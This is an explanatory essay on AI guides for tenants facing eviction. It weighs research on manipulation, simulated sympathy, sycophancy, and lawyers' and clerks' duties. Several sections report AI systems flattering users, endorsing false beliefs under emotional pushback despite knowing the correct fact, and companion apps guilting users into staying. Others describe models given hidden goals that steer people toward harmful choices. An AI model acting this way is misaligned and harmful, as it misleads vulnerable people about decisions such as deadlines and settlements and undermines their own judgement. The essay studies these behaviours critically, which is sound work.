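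If the tenant's sister said she would hate to see the tenant go through a hearing, she too would be reporting a real worry, and the tenant might rightly take it into account. The guide has no comparable place in the tenant's life, and its sentence gives her no information about the hearing, the offer or anyone whose feelings she needs to consider.

A deployer that checked only for false statements would catch the sentence about judges and probably miss the other two. To catch those two, it would also have to look for omitted facts and for appeals that make one choice feel disloyal or unkind.

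### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

The staff in this example chose their sentences on purpose, but a deployer could get the same result without anyone doing so. Its software might test thousands of replies and keep the ones that led to the most settlements. The software could end up using "Judges get annoyed with people who drag this out" even though nobody had written it or wanted tenants to believe it.

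Many philosophers would hesitate to call this manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's definition the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. That definition requires an agent who influences someone intentionally. Intention seems to separate manipulation from accident. Heavy rain on Tuesday might also put the tenant off going to court, but the rain isn't manipulating her. There is also a practical worry that calling the software a manipulator may make it easier for the deployer to blame the software.

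But people sometimes seem to manipulate others without consciously meaning to. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, but Joan would sincerely deny it. Marcia Baron argues that recklessness can be enough, as when a manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care how he gets it.

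In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces intention with function as the test for manipulation. Some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription, and the function of that design is to keep customers paying, whether or not any designer intended it. This answers the point about rain, because rain doesn't have the function of keeping tenants out of court. The sentence about judges would have that function, since the software kept it because it led to settlements.

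Klenk admits that his approach could class too much generative AI as manipulative. A chatbot produces many phrases, such as "Good luck on Tuesday", that don't reveal reasons but that nobody would call manipulative. It would help to limit the charge to replies that affect a decision, as Sunstein does when he discusses mood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some compromises. One is to say that technology exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. Another is to call an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent such influence. The second seems right for most AI guides because it keeps the responsibility with people who could have acted differently, such as those who decided to reward settlements or those who could have read a sample of the replies.

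It works less well for a general chatbot, whose behavior may come from training that nobody connected with evictions. Its developers might not have foreseen that it would push tenants to settle. But if they have evidence that it does and leave it unchanged, they are choosing to let it continue.

Some current systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text contained a plan to frighten the tenant into settling, it would be harder to claim that the system intended nothing, though philosophers would still argue about whether it had intentions in the full sense.

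Even on Klenk's view, not every harmful falsehood is manipulation. A guide built to give accurate answers might mistakenly tell the tenant that judges get annoyed, without anyone having selected the claim for its effect on her. She could still lose her home because of it, so the developers should fix the error as urgently as they would fix manipulation, but they would need to improve the guide's accuracy rather than its incentives.

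### Is simulated sympathy honest?

"I would hate to see you go through a hearing" also describes a feeling that the guide may not have. If the tenant knows she is talking to a machine, it is less clear that the guide is deceiving her.

Sunstein uses a standard definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. By that definition, the guide's sympathy hasn't deceived the tenant if she doesn't believe the guide has feelings. We don't usually accuse a bank of lying when its form letter expresses sorrow for a customer's loss. Theatre audiences cry over characters they know are invented, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on the emotions in drama as a case that may not be wrong at all. Some users may want a sympathetic manner for the same reason they want a pleasant voice.

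The other side can reply that knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican on Twitter who knows that radical accounts are trying to make her angry, but still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. The tenant might likewise know that the guide is software and still feel that contesting would let it down.

She may also know that it is a machine but believe that it cares about her, especially after weeks of conversation. Whether AI systems could have feelings is still an open question, so her belief wouldn't be absurd. The comparison with theatre is limited, because audiences don't have to decide whether to give up their homes based on the performance.

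Rubin and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI. This supports the view that disclosure makes a difference, but the sympathy in those replies may still have had an effect.

Sunstein recounts a story from the philosopher John Rawls, who served in the Pacific during the Second World War. A Lutheran pastor told the troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese fire. Rawls was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false and was using religion to comfort the troops. Sunstein calls this a form of fraud.

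A deployer that has its guide write "I care about what happens to you" may be doing something similar. The comparison is fair if the deployer chose the line because tenants who believe it are more likely to follow the guide's suggestions, but not if the deployer expects tenants to read it as ordinary politeness. A notice at the top of the screen telling tenants they are talking to AI doesn't make the comparison unfair in the first case.

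Disclosure removes much of the worry about deception, but not the pressure. Even if the guide really did hate the idea of the tenant at a hearing, saying so would still add its own feelings to one side of her decision. It could comfort her without doing that by writing, "Hearings are stressful for a lot of people. Would it help to go through what the judge will ask you?"

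## Does a warmer AI tell people less of the truth?

A deployer that wants a kind guide usually trains or instructs an AI model to sound kind, rather than scripting its comforting sentences. The change in tone may also make the model's answers less accurate.

### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The warmth of an AI system is the degree to which its wording leads people to infer friendly intent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when developers increase it. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the answers to be more empathetic and informal while keeping the same facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version. The models were GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral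 Small and Qwen.

The researchers tested the models on four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and disinformation, and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the set. The warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The rise was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and misconceptions (8.4), and smaller for disinformation (5.4) and trivia (4.9). This average is a better guide to ordinary questions than the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

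The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, in which the user expressed an emotion, stated a wrong answer as a belief, or did both. In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
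|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and admiration for the AI | 5.24 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is bad for an AI guide because the people who most want gentleness would be the most likely to get wrong answers.

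### Was the warmth to blame?

Retraining can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A deployer relying on such tests would probably not have noticed a problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points.

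The most useful check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a "cold" style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the conversations or the training process alone probably don't explain the warm models' mistakes.

The researchers also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after retraining. But when users stated false beliefs, it still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama. This result probably matters most to courts and charities, because writing an instruction is much cheaper than retraining a model.

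Friends soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other, especially when one of them is upset. The researchers propose that because AI models learn from human writing, where warm language and reluctance to contradict often appear together, training a model to use warmer language may also make it more reluctant to contradict people. Another possibility is that the people who rate answers during training reward kind ones over correct ones. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly.

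Very intense empathy can also make it harder for therapists to say something that will add to a client's burden. Adler cites an analysis of more than 80 studies in which therapists' empathy was associated with better results for clients, but notes newer research suggesting that the benefit levels off and may even reverse at the highest levels of empathy. How accurately a therapist reads a client's feelings seems to predict the outcome better than how much empathy the therapist offers.

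### A frightened tenant with the wrong deadline

None of the questions in these experiments concerned eviction or any other legal problem, so applying the results to the tenant is an inference. Suppose she has decided to contest the eviction. The court must receive her written answer by the 15th, but she has misread the papers and thinks she has until the 20th. She tells the guide this, and says she is scared and doesn't know what to write.

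She is frightened and hasn't asked about the date, so the guide has to correct her unprompted. A warm guide might tell her she has plenty of time. It might instead help her with the wording and not mention the date, which would feel just as supportive and do the same damage.

Her message contains both an emotion and a false belief, and the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher on such messages. If that gap held for deadlines, then among 1,000 tenants with the same mistake, a warm guide would leave about 121 more with the wrong date than a plainer guide would. A tenant who misses the deadline may lose without a hearing. She would then owe $2,700 instead of $1,860 on average, and give up her 40% chance of staying. If her home is worth $5,000 to her, the mistake costs her $2,840 on average ($840 plus 40% of $5,000).

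The real gap could be smaller or larger. The experiment tested sadness, anger and happiness but not fear. A guide that looks up a filing deadline on the court's website has the right answer available, which should help. But deadlines vary from place to place, so a general chatbot may be less accurate about them than about the shape of the Earth.

An AI can be kind without getting the facts wrong. For example, it could tell someone, "You have less time than you think, but it's enough. The court needs your answer by the 15th, so let's write it now."

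### Agreement about the user's own conduct

An answer is harder to check when the tenant asks whether she was right to shout at her landlord. An AI model can still be sycophantic by approving of whatever she did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

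Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot approved of their conduct felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

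In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers also varied the tone, making some answers friendly and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but approval made a large difference. It also didn't matter whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the answer.

So a warm answer that disagrees seems to do no harm of this kind. The danger is that models trained to use warm words also start to agree more, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. A deployer that wants a kind guide should therefore check what the guide asserts, because making it less friendly won't be enough if it still approves of everything.

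User ratings are a poor check on whether an AI is telling people the truth. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the approving models again. Many described these models as "objective" or "fair".

Sycophancy seems to be less common in everyday use than in tests built to provoke it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its model Claude what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they didn't. The grader was itself a version of Claude, so it may have missed some flattery a person would have noticed. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because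 they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and they have nobody to correct a bad answer.

### Is sycophantic advice worse than no advice?

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one. No group decided alone, so the experiments can't show whether people would be better off without the AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 participants using 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who made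 predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

This is probably because the chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered, and regular users have learned to discount its flattery. When the researchers instructed it to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot did.

This is good news for a tenant who is leaning towards settling and wants to hear that she is right. A sycophantic guide would give her mostly reasons to settle, but if it also mentioned her 40% chance of winning, she might still be better informed than if she had decided alone. It is less reassuring about the deadline, because a tenant who is told that the 20th is fine has no arguments to weigh, as an investor does when given a one-sided list. The participants also weren't facing the loss of their homes,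 and a frightened person may be worse at discounting flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found about what users want. But Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was much more sycophantic than commercial products, while the approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment was about as sycophantic as those products. People may prefer the current level of agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

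### A challenge to the warmth finding

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth caused the errors. They retrained three small models on conversations from the same public collection, once with warm answers and once with the original answers. Accuracy fell both times, by an average of 5.9 percentage points with the warm answers and 6.3 points with the originals across trivia, misconceptions and medicine. On this view, the models got worse because they learned from casual chats that had little to do with the test questions.

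This is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may itself have done more damage, and they don't explain why the cold models in the Oxford experiment stayed so accurate. They also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. A model that can only pick an option has much less room to soften the truth. Their test of sycophancy also couldn't reveal much extra harm from warmth, because the models already agreed with the user more than 90% of the time before retraining.

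Their results also contain some evidence against making every answer warm. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. After training on a smaller set of examples chosen to match the tests, all three models did worse on this test when every answer was warm than when the tone varied with the task. Even with varied tone, two of them scored lower than before training.

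### Newer models and emotional users

The models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and retraining on rewritten answers is only one way to give an AI a character. Large developers combine several methods and may reward accuracy and warmth together. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this but argue that many makers of companionship and counselling apps will use simple retraining like theirs. No one appears to have repeated their full experiment on the leading models of late 2026. More recent studies have examined the related problem of how models respond when the user is emotional or insistent.

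*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models with users who were set on a rash decision. One was an office worker who wanted to become a full-time writer on the strength of 500 followers and $75 a month. The facts stayed the same, but in some conversations the user expressed distress. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' support for the user's decision rose from 18.6 to 31.5 when the user expressed distress. The increase was significant in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in Claude Opus 4.8, whose support fell slightly.

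Even 31.5 is a fairly discouraging score. The scale also counts a supportive tone and praise as part of endorsement, so some of the increase may reflect kinder wording around the same advice. The result for Opus suggests that a model can respond to distress without becoming more encouraging about a bad plan.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which a simulated user with a mistaken belief kept arguing with a model for up to 25 turns. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false belief in 25% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 42%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about half. By the end, the rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start.

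Emotional appeals preceded a weaker answer more often than any other tactic, 44.3% of the time, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when a model's answers were already becoming less firm. Few tenants would argue for 25 turns about a date, but one who badly needs it to be the 20th might well push back two or three times.

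Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When Gemini and DeepSeek gave in on a factual question, their reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of the cases examined, compared with half for Claude. Better legal information alone therefore won't prevent this kind of error, because a guide could find the right deadline on the court's website, include it in its reasoning and still tell the tenant that she has until the 20th.

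A model can also make the opposite mistake and respond to the emotion but not the question. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A tenant who writes in despair still needs the filing date, even if she also needs a helpline number.

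### Training for both

Developers have some promising ways to keep a guide both kind and accurate, and the simplest is to word its instructions more carefully. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, and its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best trivia score. But instructions can have odd effects. Telling one Llama model to be warm in every answer improved its mathematics and halved its score on medical reasoning.

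Training offers more control. Shi and colleagues trained three models to use a firm tone when correcting users and a warm one when giving emotional support, and all three became somewhat less sycophantic. But even the best model still agreed with the user about 90% of the time on the sycophancy test. The researchers also assigned one tone to each subject, which wouldn't suit the tenant, whose single message needs both a firm correction and some comfort.

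Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways people push back in conversations about relationships, and had a copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7, which trained on these scenarios, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. To make the test hard, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which an older model had already been sycophantic. Anthropic does not credit the scenarios with the whole improvement, because much else changed between the two versions.

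Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' answers. For legal guides, the examples could come from experienced housing advisers, who often have to tell frightened people that they have less time than they thought. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models talk, recommends that any test of a persona change also measure accuracy in the field where people will use the model. A tenants' charity could ask its guide about filing dates before and after making it warmer, using calm and frightened messages, each with and without a mistaken date.

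## How strongly can AI steer people through their emotions?

A guide can give the tenant the right deadline and odds and still push her towards one choice. Since 2025, several experiments on companion apps, purchases, investments, politics and health have helped show how well such pushes work. None took place in a court or a benefits office, so their results apply to the tenant only indirectly.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

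Companion apps offer users an AI friend or partner, and most of them earn more when people keep chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how the chatbots in six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging a few messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app.

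The auditors judged 37.4% of the replies in five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none, so a friendly chatbot doesn't have to behave this way. The audit can't show why the others did. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and some may have written a clingy partner on purpose.

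The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,161 people, who each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Part of the wording | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
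|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | | 16 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Guilt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds |

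All five tactics kept people chatting longer, with time rising about sixfold at most. According to the paper's abstract, engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that figure can't refer to time.

Curiosity helped to explain why the promise of "one more thing" worked so well, but people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Anger led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off, but didn't explain why they stayed longer. Guilt explained neither, even when the reply seemed designed to cause it. The study also included a review of 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Others were less patient, and one asked the chatbot, "Are you threatening me?"

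A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people confirmed the effect of the "one more thing" reply, which worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. At least one emotional tactic, then, evidently works without attachment. This matters for institutional guides because a tenant who uses one for a few minutes on a single evening has no time to grow attached to it.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary company's app. Replies that used guilt or restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A deployer that relied on complaints would therefore probably notice if its guide begged people to stay, but not if it used curiosity to keep them there.

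Keeping people in a chat for 82 extra seconds doesn't show that an AI could get them to give up a home. Staying another minute is a minor decision, and people may resist harder when more is at stake. A message that delays someone's exit can also be useful. "Before you go, the court needs your answer by the 15th" keeps the tenant in the chat longer, but it also tells her about a deadline she needs to know.

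### AI with a hidden goal

Experiments in which people ask an AI for help with a decision are closer to the tenant's situation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about either money or emotional matters, such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

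The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three AIs. One tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option. The third had a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dilemmas | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
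| Financial dilemmas | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful AI and 62.3% for the one with the hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. Adding the tactics barely changed these results.

The AI with tactics also rarely tried to make people feel bad. In the emotional dilemmas, 45.8% of its replies tried to make people feel good, and 5.1% used guilt. Most people noticed nothing wrong. In those dilemmas, 86.4% of the people whose AI had only a hidden goal called it helpful, compared with 87.1% of those whose AI was trying to help. If a guide steered the tenant towards settling, she might well feel it as kindness.

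These choices were imaginary, and the sample was small. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, which tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants gave their opinion, then either discussed the topic with the AI or read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by putting some of their bonus payment into the investment plan they had chosen.

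In both versions, the AI had a hidden goal of moving people towards one side. In one, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

On policy and investments, talking to the AI generally changed people's opinions more than reading the cards did, and it also affected some of their actions. Telling the AI to manipulate people mostly made no further difference, except that the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held about investments and changed more minds about supplements. Neither version had a significant effect on what people did about supplements.

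This wasn't because the AI had ignored its instructions. In the policy conversations, an automated grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they hadn't, but the effect was about the same.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's opinions and actions. Attacks on other people or groups were associated with more change in opinions, as were attempts to make people distrust what was around them. The researchers corrected these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. They are also only correlations. The AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make these appeals look less effective than they were.

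### Does emotion work better than argument?

Neither study measures the tone effect, the change in people's choices when the same information is given in a different emotional tone, because the AI's facts and arguments could vary along with its tone. The AIs without special tactics were also free to appeal to emotion, and Gemini sometimes did. So the results don't show that emotion is harmless, but they give little reason to think that emotional tactics reliably beat argument.

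Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments on political persuasion by a team led by Hackenburg, in which an AI's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information it gave. If the same holds for legal advice, the most effective way for a guide to push the tenant towards settling could be to list many true reasons to settle. A deployer could not prevent this by removing every emotional phrase from its guide.

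We should therefore worry more about the guide's goal than about the emotional phrases it can use. The tenant may be fairly easy to steer, because she probably knows little about eviction law and will depend on the guide for facts as well as comfort. But she may think harder than someone choosing between imaginary products. We can't tell from these experiments which matters more, and frightened people with a real case might respond differently from paid volunteers.

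Even a small effect could do a lot of harm. Suppose that 1,000 tenants each have a 40% chance of winning and value their homes at $5,000, so contesting leaves each of them $1,340 better off on average. If a guide persuades 5% of them to settle instead, those 50 tenants together lose $67,000 on average. In the emotional dilemmas, the hidden goal changed almost six times that share of decisions.

### Loneliness and dependence

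Steering could also build up slowly if people come to depend on an AI. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence in a four-week trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a version with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

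In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't control how long anyone used it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the drop.

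The expressive voice didn't make people more dependent than text did. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the voice were slightly less dependent. But that adjustment may leave out part of the voice's effect, because the voice itself led people to spend more time with ChatGPT (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text).

Later trials varied the AI's friendliness more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. In the trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

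Versions of the AI that sought a relationship left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points. These versions didn't measurably improve people's emotional or social health, and people found them no more helpful than the colder versions. A moderately friendly version produced the strongest attachment, while the most effusive one put some people off.

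People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and their emotional health was very slightly worse at the end of the trial. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned to personal topics than among those who chose their own topics. This difference is a reason not to assume that talking about feelings always makes people dependent, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two trials used different comparison groups and measures.

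Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and found that, a month later, the AI's friendliness had no effect on their health or their wish for AI companionship. This is reassuring about a tenant who asks a guide for help once, but less so about someone who uses a probation department's app for a year or a prisoner with few other people to talk to. Even a tenant who doesn't become attached to the guide can sign a settlement after one conversation.

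### Users who hand over their judgement

A tenant can also let an AI guide decide for her even if it doesn't push her to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI graders to assess the risk that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

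Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships (about 8%) and health (about 5%). Some users asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives, sent them, and then regretted it. One summary includes the remark "I should have listened to my own intuition."

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The graders found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, though many people who regret following advice won't go back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues accept that asking for direction isn't necessarily a problem. A tenant without a lawyer has good reason to ask someone who knows more than she does. It becomes a problem if the guide tells her to settle without finding out how much her home matters to her.

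The risks and signs of actual harm were both more common when users were vulnerable or treated Claude as an authority. These associations don't prove that fear or deference causes the harm, but the deployer of an institutional guide should expect both risk factors to be more common among its users than among Claude's. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, and the share would surely be higher for a guide to evictions. People may also defer more to a chatbot with the court's name on it.

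### How steering can arise without a plan

The experiments gave AI systems a hidden goal on purpose. A guide could acquire a similar goal through its training, its memory or its deployer's targets.

To train a chatbot on approval, developers have people rate its answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If frightened people prefer answers that make the decision for them, the chatbot may learn to give more such answers. The tenant would rate the conversation tonight, when she feels relieved, two weeks before she has to leave.

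There is some evidence for parts of this process. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and found that those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users showed regret about something they had done, but most people rate a conversation before they could regret anything. Kirk and colleagues found another way early opinions can mislead. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation.

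However, ratings don't automatically produce a manipulative chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score how helpful, honest and harmless answers are. They used 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgement, and picked the answers that the model scored highest. The share of answers in which Claude did this hardly changed, so the scoring model was neither encouraging the problem nor preventing it.

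Training or selecting for engagement carries a similar risk. If a deployer keeps whichever version of its guide holds people's attention longest, it might end up with one that always has something more to say. A company that also makes companion apps could easily make this mistake, but a court has little reason to want long conversations.

Memory could make steering more personal. Suppose the tenant once told the guide that she worries about her son changing schools. A guide that remembers this could help her find out whether he can stay at his school. It could also mention her son whenever she leans towards the choice it has learned to discourage.

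The evidence that memory adds much to AI's influence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's personalities were more persuasive, and another in which personalization made little difference. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect on how attached people became. But the AI in that trial didn't have the goal of changing anyone's decision, so the trial doesn't rule out a danger from combining memory with such a goal.

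The goal a deployer sets is probably the most serious route to manipulation in institutions. A benefits office might tell its guide to "help people resolve problems without an appeal where possible", and the manager who wrote this may only want to save claimants trouble. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an instruction can look harmless because it only states a goal. But Gemini used manipulative tactics in some of its replies even when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive anyone.

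The claimant would also struggle to notice the target. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) objects to similar concealment in companion apps that insert undisclosed advertising into friendly conversation, because users think they are having an ordinary exchange.

Suppose the office refuses 10,000 claims a year and 1,500 people appeal. After it introduces the guide, only 1,200 do. If 40% of the 300 missing appeals would have succeeded, 120 people have lost money they were owed. The office would have to review a sample of refusals that nobody had appealed to find them.

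## Whose side is the guide on, and what does it owe the person?

People can't see a lawyer's thoughts any more than they can see a chatbot's instructions. They trust lawyers partly because the profession has rules about whom a lawyer serves, what she may say about a client's choice and what she must keep secret. Court clerks, victim advocates and counsellors work under other rules. Comparing these roles helps show what an AI guide owes the person it guides, and which deployers can provide it.

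### Lawyers, clerks and counsellors

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to use independent judgement and give candid advice, and allows her to discuss moral, economic, social and political factors. That list is illustrative and omits emotions, but the official comments address the client's feelings directly. A lawyer may try to keep up a client's morale and put bad news "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", but she may not withhold it just because the client won't like it. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle. A lawyer who thought the landlord's offer was poor could tell the tenant so, but would have to respect the tenant's decision if she chose to accept it.

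Therapeutic jurisprudence left open whether a guide may wait until the next day to tell a very distressed tenant about her chances, and the comments to Rule 1.4 help answer this. A lawyer may delay information when the client would probably react imprudently to hearing it at once. The comments give the example of a psychiatric diagnosis that the examining psychiatrist says would harm the client. But a lawyer may not withhold anything for her own convenience or anyone else's. By this standard, a guide could perhaps wait an evening if the tenant was in crisis and she had no deadline to meet. It couldn't wait until she had signed an agreement, or keep quiet because its deployer preferred settlements.

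A court clerk serves the landlord as well as the tenant, so he can't take her side. He can tell her which form to file and when, but not whether to accept the landlord's offer. The line between information and advice is blurry. John Greacen, an American court administrator, complained in a 1995 article, "No Legal Advice from Court Personnel", that courts forbade staff to give legal advice without defining it. Staff who are unsure where the line is may refuse to answer too many questions. A tenant who needs to know whether she has to come to court on Tuesday may be told to consult a lawyer she can't afford.

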